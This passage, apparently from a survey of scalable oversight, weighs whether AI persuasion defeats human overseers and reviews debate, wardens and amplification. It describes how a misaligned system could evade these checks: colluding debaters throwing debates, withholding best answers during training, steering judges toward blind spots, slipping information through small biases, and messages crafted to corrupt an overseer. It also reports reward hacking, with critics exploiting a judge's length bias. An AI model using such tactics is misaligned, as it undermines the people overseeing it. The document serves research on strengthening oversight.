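Users also noticed that something was wrong. Compared with people who used the ordinary chatbot, they rated theirs as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

These results count against the idea that an AI could easily reshape people's opinions through passing remarks. They count less against Rushing's example of the politician, whose AI made its accusation openly. Velez and colleagues had told their chatbot to be restrained and had not trained it to persuade. The engineer's position is also closer to the open conversation, because her job is to read about the system's proposed change, so the system doesn't have to wait for her to bring it up.

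### From the public to an overseer

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public with no training in judging AI. An engineer would at least know that the system might be trying to win her approval, and even a short warning seems to help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that a chatbot may have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no further detectable difference.

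About half of the effect remained despite the warning. It is unclear whether the warning made people more discerning or just harder to persuade of anything, which would be much less useful in an overseer.

Professional knowledge gives incomplete protection too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice that some of them received, and these physicians scored significantly lower. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. No system was trying to deceive the physicians, so ignorance or misplaced trust misled them more than skilled persuasion did. Still, they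 followed bad advice despite having the kind of training that people often propose for overseers.

A different procedure might help more than a longer course. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. The engineer could study the change and write down her own assessment before she opens the system's note. This works only for changes she can understand without the note, and the most advanced systems will probably propose many that she can't.

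The experiments also differ from real oversight in other ways, and it is hard to say whether an overseer would be easier or harder to persuade than the participants were. Participants risked a few pounds at most, and someone responsible for a city's electricity should be more careful. An overseer can also run tests, whereas participants couldn't test an opinion about tax policy in 14 minutes. But the participants could follow everything the persuader said, while an overseer may face a subject that no human fully understands. She may also have heard only one side, a problem that trials of debate address by giving the persuader an opponent.

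Even better-designed experiments could only measure existing systems, but the objection is about future ones. An average effect of 13 points is not enough to predict whether a much more capable system would move people by 20 points or 90.

### Superhuman and unbounded persuasion

Superhuman persuasion means persuading people better than the best humans can under the same conditions. Unbounded persuasion means being able to bring any person to any belief or action through messages alone. A system can be superhuman with a lead of only a few points, though people often confuse the two. Today's systems are already superhuman in written conversation with strangers, at least against the experts that researchers have tested. They are nowhere near unbounded. They converted 48% of the opponents and won fewer than half of the quiz questions on which they argued for the wrong answer, whereas an unbounded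 persuader would have converted every opponent and won every question.

People also varied widely around these averages. In the quiz, one participant followed Claude's advice only 10% of the time, while others followed it on every question, whether it was right or wrong. The weak form of the objection requires only that some people defer this much, and a developer who picks a single overseer might pick one of them.

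The difference between superhuman and unbounded persuasion matters for the design of oversight. Suppose five engineers, all inclined to reject an unsafe change, review it, and the system has a 48% chance of winning over each one, the rate at which the AI won over opponents of a policy. If their decisions are independent, it has about a 46% chance of winning a majority but only a 2.5% chance of winning all five. Requiring all five to approve would therefore stop this superhuman persuader nearly every time, whereas an unbounded one would get past any number of reviewers. In practice the protection would be weaker, because engineers with similar training who read the same note would tend to make the same mistakes. Unanimity would also block some safe changes, since a single doubtful engineer could veto them.

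## Debate: when an equally able opponent answers

Debate adds a second AI system, as persuasive as the first, which gains by exposing the first one's errors. Requiring five engineers to approve a grid change means the first system has to persuade more people, but all five still hear only one side. In a debate, a system arguing for a falsehood must beat an equally skilled opponent that is arguing for the truth.

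### The rules

Irving and colleagues set out the basic game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater told her the most that was true and useful.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts both to win more often.

In this version, the debaters choose their own sides and may even give the same answer. Most trials assign sides, because the researchers want to see what happens when a debater lies. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer before the judge and nobody opposes it. The persuasion objection describes something very similar to consultancy, so the comparison shows how much an opponent helps.

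In one experiment, the honest debater won more often when the debaters had to state their answers first. Irving's team tested this with handwritten digits and an image classifier as the judge. The debaters saw the whole digit, while the judge saw only six pixels, three chosen by each debater. Debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate.

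A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose the two systems disagree about a second-by-second simulation of the grid that covers 1,048,576 seconds, or about twelve days. The system defending the change claims that every district has power at the end, and its opponent denies it. The defender must then describe the grid at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains the error. They keep halving the disputed stretch, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single second. The engineer checks that second, a millionth of the simulation, and knows who was wrong.

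Irving and colleagues generalised this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time and no help can answer questions in a class called P. If one system can give her a solution to check, she can answer questions in NP. If two debaters play perfectly, she can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who should win from any position in a board game with a limited number of moves. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

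### A judge who checks small steps

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who always checks a small step correctly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the first assumption with a version of debate in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing power is limited.

That version also handles simulations that involve chance, where simple halving fails. If the weather is random, a liar could choose it second by second so that each step looks plausible but the twelve days together are far too lucky to believe. The newer version prevents this by combining random numbers from both sides at every step, so neither side can choose the weather alone. The result still requires that small errors in individual steps don't add up to a large error at the end.

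The assumption that the judge checks the small steps correctly is harder to drop. Suppose the engineer misjudges one second in 10,000. If her mistakes are random, a liar who has to defend one false second has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting away with it. Now suppose she is always wrong about one rare kind of second, in which two breakers operate in an unusual order. The simulation contains about 105 such seconds, and the liar only needs to hide the false step in one of them. The liar may then win every time, even though the engineer is still 99.99% accurate.

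According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, averaging out noise is not enough, because a debate also has to give the right result where people are consistently wrong.

### Two persuaders and one verdict

According to the persuasion objection, a capable enough system can get any verdict it wants. But if two such systems want opposite verdicts, at least one will fail. If they are equally persuasive, persuasive power can't determine the winner, so the result must depend on something else, such as the truth or who spoke last.

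Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players, offer a simple way to put numbers on this. Let s be the honest debater's skill rating minus the liar's, and let t be the number of rating points that having the truth is worth before a particular judge. The honest side then wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(t + s)/400))

| Truth advantage, t | Skill difference, s | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|
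| 200 | 0 | 76% |
| 200 | −200 | 50% |
| 200 | −400 | 24% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −100 | 0 | 36% |

If arguing for the truth is worth 200 Elo points, the honest side wins 76% of debates between equally skilled debaters. A liar who is 200 points more skilled wins half the time, and one who is 400 points more skilled wins 76% of the time. Debate therefore needs evenly matched debaters, so Irving and colleagues propose having the same model play both sides.

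Now suppose both debaters become far more persuasive. The skill difference stays at zero, but t might shrink, because the engineer finds whatever she has just read completely convincing. At t = 0, debate has failed, because her verdicts are random and no longer depend on whether the change is safe. But neither system reliably gets its way, which is what the objection predicts would happen. The developers could also discover the problem by running debates about changes with known flaws, or by asking the engineer for her opinion after every statement and seeing whether it ever settles. They could then refuse to install anything on the basis of such a debate.

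Noisy verdicts do less harm in training than in deployment. If the honest side wins 55% of debates, honesty still earns more reward than lying on average, and training over many thousands of debates should favour it. But 45% of the verdicts would be wrong, and an engineer who relied on them to make changes to a power grid would soon cause a blackout.

Debate between equals produces mostly false verdicts only if t is negative, meaning that falsehood is easier to argue than truth. This is surely the case for some questions. "Power comes back four seconds sooner" takes one line, while explaining why the missing delay is dangerous may take three pages and require some knowledge of how breakers fail. The truth may be worth 200 points on average and still be a handicap on this question. A debater that can choose its falsehoods will look for those where t is lowest, so the average is a poor measure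 of how safe the engineer is.

A message that took over the engineer's mind would also defeat debate, because her opinion would no longer respond to anything the other side wrote. Irving's team think a single short sentence is unlikely to do this, so they would keep statements short. An attack would then need several statements, and the opponent could point it out before it succeeded. They also think developers might notice a successful attack during training, because a debater that had found one might suddenly start winning whenever it spoke first. They concede that developers would notice too late if the first successful attack set a misaligned system free.

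### Trials with people and models as judges

In early trials, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that human judges made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy, and that their confidence matched their accuracy better. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what the persuasion objection might lead one to expect.

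When judges got a debate wrong, Khan and colleagues usually blamed the honest debater for picking poor quotations. In consultancy, they found 14 cases in which a judge accepted a wrong answer without plausible evidence for it. Training can probably teach debaters to pick better quotations, but it can't help the judge in a consultancy, where nobody is arguing for the right answer.

These results depended partly on the hidden text. In a 2024 study of weak models judging strong ones, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also used tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Stronger debaters still made the judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work. So some of the benefit in the earlier trials came from debaters showing judges evidence the judges lacked. The grid engineer has access to all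 the code, so she is more like the judges who could see everything. But with several thousand lines to read, she may still need somebody to show her where to look.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debate on people's existing beliefs. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, both about one of ten scientific or technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges answered before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, judges' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

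The rise is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 afterwards. The debate group, unlike the consultancy group, started out worse than chance, so part of the gain may be a return to chance. If all 92 had guessed at random, they would have got 53 or more right about one time in eleven. Still, the result fits the idea that an opponent helps, since the same model persuading alone produced no improvement.

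Models judged less consistently than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. This is a problem for oversight schemes in which a model does most of the judging for a person.

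*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* helps explain the mixed results. It paired strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, and compared a model defending its answer alone with one that also faced a critic. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its criticisms instead of just summarising them.

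In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, so most of the improvement came from one independent critique. An engineer might get much of what debate offers from a single critical reply to the system's note, if she follows it up. But the study tested how well judges labelled answers and did not train any debaters, and training might teach them to use the later rounds better.

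Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how well a weaker overseer can oversee a stronger system in debate and three other oversight games. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger player normally wins about ten games out of eleven, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, the highest rate among the four games. Success fell in all four as the gap grew. Debate gave the overseer much better odds than the difference in strength might suggest, but it still failed nearly half the time, which is too often to rely on it for approving changes to a power grid.

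### Steering towards a judge's blind spots

Judge hacking appeared even in the game with handwritten digits. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits. But the lies that beat an honest debater exploited the judge's weaknesses. They were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, because a 5 looks like an 8 and a 4 looks like a 9 when only a few pixels are visible.

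In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for similar weaknesses in people. They had 369 people read debates about detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, unnecessary jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to tell which tricks worked.

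In the notation above, a trick adds to a debater's score whether or not the debater is telling the truth. If both debaters use tricks equally well, the effects should roughly cancel, unless some tricks work better for liars. The experiment was not designed to find such tricks.

It also gave the opponent no chance to point out fallacies, which is an important part of debate. To isolate the effect of the tricks, the researchers rewrote only the tricky side's speeches. Only 30% of the participants correctly identified which side was using a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everybody else. An opponent that pointed out the tricks might therefore remove much of their effect, though people who spot tricks unaided may simply be better judges.

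Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the honest side spoke second may have been harder. Developers can guard against an order effect by having both sides speak at once, or by running each debate twice, once in each order.

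In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help if the jurors make different mistakes, but if they share a bias, combining their votes can make the result worse.

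Suppose 25 engineers judge debates independently, and each is right 60% of the time. A majority of them is then right about 85% of the time. But if the liar finds a subject on which each engineer is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and the developers would do better to ask one engineer.

In the trial with scientific claims, human juries that voted after reading a debate did fairly well. They were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate afterwards did not make them more accurate. Larger juries of AI models were not reliably more accurate than smaller ones. When all the jurors were copies of one model, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In juries of different models, the reverse was true. A jury of engineers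 with similar training may have some of the same weakness as a jury of copies.

### Training with debate

In the trials with human judges, the debaters followed instructions, whereas training gives a debater thousands of attempts to discover what the judge rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* examined this on mathematics problems with known answers. One model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. The researchers kept the known answers out of training and used them to check when the judge was being fooled.

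Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as at the start. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the known answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the peak being higher, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

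But in the first attempts, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards length. Its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but made it harder for the critic to explain subtle errors. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and also found that training improved the solutions, but their critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

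The critic's role was easier to exploit before that judge. The same model played both parts, so a difference in general ability can't explain these failures. Developers may therefore have to adjust the rules until neither role has an unfair advantage, and repeat this for every new judge. They can measure the imbalance in mathematics, where they know the answers, but this would be much harder in the tasks for which they most need debate.

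### Arguments too tangled to refute

An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument for it goes wrong. *Debate update*, which reported such arguments in trials with human debaters, calls this the obfuscated argument problem. The researchers had no fix at the time and thought the problem might be an important limitation for amplification as well as debate.

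Suppose the system defending the grid change gives a 1,000-step safety argument with one wrong step. Its opponent has simulated the change and seen two breakers close at once, so it knows the conclusion is false. But each step looks sound on its own, and repeatedly halving the argument finds the error only if the opponent can tell which half contains it. If the opponent has to guess, the debate will probably end at a sound step and the engineer will side with the liar, even if the liar doesn't know where the error is either.

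Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a way to address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Their debate has two systems, a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator only has to state how likely each claim is to be true, without finding the error. The prover then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong and argues that it should be higher or lower, and the debate continues on that claim alone. If the prover's argument is so tangled that the prover can't find the flaw itself, it will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

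This works only for stable arguments, meaning those where small changes in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument isn't stable. If each step independently has a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being right. At 99.9% per step, that falls to about 37%. Nobody could settle by debate whether a step deserves 99.9% or 99.99%. A stable argument might rest on several independent kinds of evidence, so that it would still hold if any one of them failed. The guarantee doesn't cover true conclusions whose only proof is long and fragile.

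The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists reducing this requirement as an open problem. So an opponent only as able as the persuader may not be enough to counter obfuscated arguments.

### Collusion between the debaters

Debate also depends on the two systems opposing each other. Two copies of a misaligned model might share the goal of getting an unsafe change installed, and the one assigned to argue against it could deliberately raise weak objections. They could take turns losing so that each won half its debates, as in a fair contest.

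A debater that cares only about winning has a reason to break such an arrangement, because it can win any debate by revealing what its opponent is hiding. Irving and colleagues therefore warn against the tempting idea of rewarding both debaters when both appear honest, since they could then collect the reward by telling the same lie. A system that cares more about installing the change than about winning is much harder to deal with. Training would tend to weaken its habit of throwing debates, but only if it sometimes tried a better argument and was rewarded for it. AISI's list of open problems includes exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answers so that training can't reinforce them.

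Irving's team suggests giving each debater access to the other's internal calculations, which would make an intentional lie easy for the opponent to detect. This helps if the opponent is trying to expose lies, but two colluding systems could use the same access to coordinate. Developers could also insert known flaws into some grid changes and check whether the opposing system reports them, although a careful colluder would report any flaw that looked like a test.

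### Correct verdicts with side effects

A debater may have many ways to win, and it can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. For example, the system opposing the grid change might persuade the engineer to reject it, but illustrate every point with an accident that a human operator caused. She would reach the right verdict but might also come away thinking that the grid would be safer without human operators.

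*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives a mathematical version of this problem. It analyses a form of debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any of them. An honest report can be slightly too high or too low without losing the debate, so a debater can use those small differences to convey information about an unrelated matter. Each round may convey very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for a consistent slant over several rounds leaves less room for this but gives the judge more work.

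The result concerns the information in the debate, not what people come to believe after reading it. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that the effect on beliefs may be small, at least for now, since eight weeks of covert remarks by a chatbot hardly changed people's political views. But an engineer who reads long debates every day would see far more of a system's chosen examples than most of those users saw of the chatbot's arguments. Even if all her verdicts were correct, the debates could still have changed her other opinions.

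### Wardens

The engineer could instead have an AI adviser of her own, which takes fewer resources than a debate and means she no longer hears only from the persuader. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a second model that reads a person's conversation with an AI and privately warns them of possible manipulation. The warden cannot block messages or see the other model's private reasoning, and the person can ignore its warnings.

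In one experiment, 120 people made decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. Sometimes the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time when unwatched and 30.4% of the time when a weaker model, called a warden, watched it. In simulations with AI models in place of the people, wardens much less capable than the manipulator also gave substantial protection.

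This suggests that exposing manipulation may take less skill than manipulating, at least when the manipulator hasn't practised against the warden. Here it was just following a prompt. In training, a system would learn which messages the warden fails to flag, much as the critic learned what the mathematics judge would accept. Debate trains both sides, so the opponent can learn to answer new tricks.

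Unlike a debater, a warden looks for signs of manipulation and doesn't have to show that the advice is wrong. It may therefore miss a false claim made in good faith or cast doubt on honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, adding a warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision that the AI rightly recommended. In the hiring task, the warden too often mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the choice, and the AI couldn't reply to the accusation.

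## Amplification: limiting what any one person reads

In a debate, or with a warden's help, the grid engineer still reads what a persuader wrote. Amplification already splits hard questions into easier ones, so developers could also protect her by splitting them further, until no piece that anyone reads is big enough to hold a message that would win the reader over.

Paul Christiano, the amplification paper's first author, described this idea in 2016. He accepts that some messages, which he calls attacks, would make a human overseer stop cooperating, whether through trickery, threats or an argument more convincing than it should be. He grants much of premise 1 and targets premise 3 by designing a channel too narrow to carry an attack.

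Adding copies of the same person reduces random lapses but does not make an attack harder. If a copy of the engineer would approve an unsafe change on a random impulse one day in a million, and the lapses are independent, a majority of three copies will go wrong on about three days in a trillion. But if a clever argument convinces one copy, it convinces all of them, however many there are. Christiano calls the reduction of random lapses reliability amplification. Security amplification means making attacks harder to find.

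### Splitting until the pieces are safe

Security amplification needs a measure of how complex a question is. Christiano imagines a person with no ill intent who picks questions at random, by any method she likes. Half the time, she first picks some other question at random and then takes one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that she ends up with the question Q, its complexity is

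k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, a question with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. A complex question would therefore hardly ever come up innocently, though it may be short. If a system searched for a message that breaks the engineer's judgement, the message it found would normally be very complex in this sense.

Let A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and B the complexity of the hardest basic question, meaning one that nobody can split further. Christiano's argument requires A to be greater than B. Every basic question is then too simple to contain an attack, and the group can split any question of complexity A or more into pieces below A. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on one member. Developers can build a larger group whose members are themselves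 groups, and repeat this step. The simplest attack gets more complex each time, until nobody could realistically find one.

The pieces get simpler only if it is hard to tell which question they came from. Suppose every question splits into 16 smaller ones. The imagined person takes this route half the time and then picks one of the 16 pieces, so a piece has at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it. "When did this relay last fail?" might come up in 64 equally likely questions about the grid. It is then at least twice as probable as any one of them, which makes it at least one bit simpler. A piece that could have come from only one question isn't guaranteed to be simpler. Christiano expected somebody to find a better definition of complexity.

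### Passing text along unread

The group also has to handle the system's safety note, which may contain an attack. Christiano's method for this, meta-execution, lets a group process a text that no member reads in full. In his example, the phrase "not playing solitaire" makes any reader malfunction. One copy receives only "the sentence made of the words [x]", and she can pass [x] on without seeing the words it stands for. Other copies each see one word and answer questions about it. The group gradually works out that somebody is not doing a certain activity, without anyone reading the three words together. An attacker now has to get the group to write the phrase itself, and the copies can make that harder by varying their wording at random.

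An argument that is too convincing is a harder case, because somebody has to judge it eventually. The group would judge it one step at a time, with questions such as "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?", and then check whether the record of those judgements justifies the conclusion. Christiano had trouble imagining a plainly wrong argument that still looked sound at every level of checking, and he wasn't sure such an argument would count as an attack. But the obfuscated arguments in the debate trials were close to what he described, since each step looked sound and the conclusion was false.

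Some judgements are hunches that nobody can split into smaller questions. The group can still ask the same question with different details and treat each answer as one piece of evidence. For example, if a vivid accident report makes the engineer reject a change, other copies of the engineer could consider the same change with a less vivid report.

Christiano later wrote that meta-execution can't work on its own. He also noted that security amplification doesn't directly protect an overseer from the system she is training, which matters more for the persuasion objection. Security amplification makes a group harder to attack, but developers then train a new system to imitate that group, and an overseer has to judge whether the new system learned what it should have. To do that, she has to understand why the system does what it does, and limiting what she reads doesn't give her that understanding.

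### Counting the queries

People can partly test whether the basic questions are simple enough to be safe. Christiano imagined hiring people to make up queries at random and try them on a thoughtful overseer who knew about all the dangers anybody had thought of. One person who produces a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week makes about 200,000 a year, so ten people make about 2 million a year and would need 50 years to make 100 million. But people who look for attacks should find them more often than chance would, and Christiano guessed 10 to 1,000 times as often. A year's work by the ten would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries.

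He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attack, and fairly unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰. He didn't know where in between the attacks would start. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, worked out roughly how much an overseer could read at each limit:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
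| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The overseer can read more words of typical English because much of it is predictable, so each word carries only about 2.6 bits of information. But a 300-word note is still far outside this range, since at that rate there are about 10²³⁵ possible notes of that length. There are about 10⁴³ possible messages of 55 words, the length of the constrained AI's messages, which still moved people by nearly ten points.

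If testers try 100 million random queries and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 million such queries are attacks. If the rate were higher, they would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one.

That is reassuring about random queries, but a persuader doesn't choose at random. Suppose the overseer may read any of 10³⁰ queries and one in 10²⁰ is an attack, so the set contains ten billion attacks. Testers who tried 100 million random queries would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding any of them. An optimiser needs to find only one, and it searches the set for queries that work.

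If the set has only 10⁸ queries, the testers can avoid this problem by trying every one. They should go through the list in order, because 100 million random draws would miss about 37% of it. Even a complete test could miss a query that is harmless in the morning but works on somebody who is tired or has just read a certain other query. The trained copies can start each piece with no memory of the others, but a human overseer remembers the last thousand, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows how small amounts of information can add up over many rounds.

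### What a narrow channel costs

Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day with a question and can read as much of it as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only items from a fixed, limited set and passes everything else on unread. Christiano's argument for security depends on the overseer being low-bandwidth.

If there are 10⁸ possible items, 500 people could write down an answer to every one within a year. Developers could then replace the engineer with a lookup table of those answers. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts a system could do a job by consulting such a table, however many times, should also doubt that it could do the job with a low-bandwidth overseer.

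Limiting what each copy reads does the most damage to skills that people can't put into words. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has discussed amplification with Christiano at length, gave the example of translation. Someone who translates a whole sentence uses knowledge of French that she can't explain, and most of that knowledge is useless if each copy sees only two words. Christiano accepts this loss. He says that after enough splitting, the group may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary.

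The group would then have to learn from outside experts, which brings back the original problem. Dai pointed out that an expert who reads large pieces may fall for an attack, but can't pass on everything they know if they read only small ones.

Christiano is more hopeful about pictures. He played three rounds of a game in which debaters argued about what an image showed, supporting each claim with a simpler one until they disagreed about a single pixel. He thought the honest side could win quite easily, which suggests that a group could classify an image that no member had seen. Dai replied that people can tell two similar faces apart without knowing how they differ, so they couldn't break that judgement down. An experienced engineer may likewise sense that something is wrong with a circuit diagram long before she can say what, and a low-bandwidth scheme would lose that warning.

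Splitting also takes a lot of labor. If the group splits each question into 16 and repeats this five times, it ends up with 16⁵, or about a million, basic questions. At 30 seconds each, one person would need more than four working years to answer them all for a single grid change, so trained copies would have to do nearly all of the work.

Christiano thinks that a safe system has to be about as capable and cheap as the unsafe alternatives, or developers will use those instead. A commenter under Saunders's post saw whether amplification can manage this as one of the main uncertainties. If explicit reasoning in small steps can't match one person who thinks intuitively for longer, even on a huge budget, the scheme has a serious problem.

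A high-bandwidth overseer avoids many of these drawbacks but loses the protection of limiting what each copy reads. Suppose each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of encountering an attack that corrupts it, and one corrupted copy can corrupt the rest through its answers. A group of a million copies then has a 63% chance of failing.

Dai suggested a compromise in which a high-bandwidth group designs the low-bandwidth overseer. Another commenter objected that a corrupted group might hide an attack in the design that could corrupt the people who checked it. The reply was that a smaller group might be enough for the design work. With 10,000 copies instead of a million, the chance of failure in this example falls to 1%.

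### Questions that change when people split them

Splitting can also cause harm when there is no attacker. In one of Christiano's examples, a member of the group asks, "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" The description will be slightly wrong, and a search for the best behaviour can take that mistake to an extreme without leaving the user any chance to correct it, even though both questions sound innocent. Christiano would have the member ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values. This wording gives the group a reason to check, because it makes clear that the description is a guess.

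Dai doubts that members who see only small pieces could help the user properly. Understanding an ambiguous request takes a feel for language and people, and this understanding may be no easier to break into steps than translation. Dai expects such a group to take instructions too literally. If the user told it to make money, it might hack into a bank without realising that the user would object.

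Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, probably an easy one to avoid. He wants a guarantee against a narrower kind of failure, such as a system hiding the hacking because it knows the user would stop it. He expects the group to get better at understanding people as it grows. Dai acknowledged misunderstanding what Christiano was promising, but asked how anyone could find out, without building the system, whether that skill would develop. Christiano called Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive.

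Both were relying largely on intuition, so it is hard to say who is right. Saunders became more nervous about amplification after realising that it depends on low-bandwidth overseers, because people would have to solve several hard problems before they could start, such as how to split tricky philosophical questions into tiny steps. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai has since suggested that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. Dai thinks this could take decades.

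### A trial with film reviews

Amplification has had few realistic tests. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among schemes that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still treats it as an open question which tasks people can usefully split. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether such schemes work for research tasks with no clear standard of success.

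The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument together when each sees only one small step. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made a true or false claim about each, supporting it with smaller claims and short quotations. Other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw and assessed only one step, and the group accepted a claim only if it rated every step as likely to be valid.

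Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the best rule for combining the judges' estimates, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose that rule after seeing the results, and the judges disagreed so much that the choice of rule made a big difference. Under another rule, the group accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

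Judges accepted some false claims because they saw too little of the text. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that the reviewer was describing immature adults, but this was hard to show in a short quotation. Limiting what judges read may keep out a long, seductive argument, but it may also make selective quotation more effective, because judges can't see the context that would expose it.

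*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes an alternative for tasks that don't split easily. Each specialist rules out wrong answers in their own field, and developers train the system on those judgments. This helps when overseers lack knowledge, since nobody has to understand the whole problem. But it divides the work by expertise instead of by length, so it doesn't by itself reduce how much of a persuader's message each specialist reads.

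### Small checks as a proof

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when several small checks are safer than one large one. An AI makes a claim, and a person with limited time checks details of it. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed. This limits the chance that she accepts a false claim, whatever the AI writes, provided that her chance of carrying out each check correctly never falls below a known level. The persuasion objection casts doubt on that condition when she has to weigh a long argument, but the condition is much more plausible when she only has to compare two times in a timetable.

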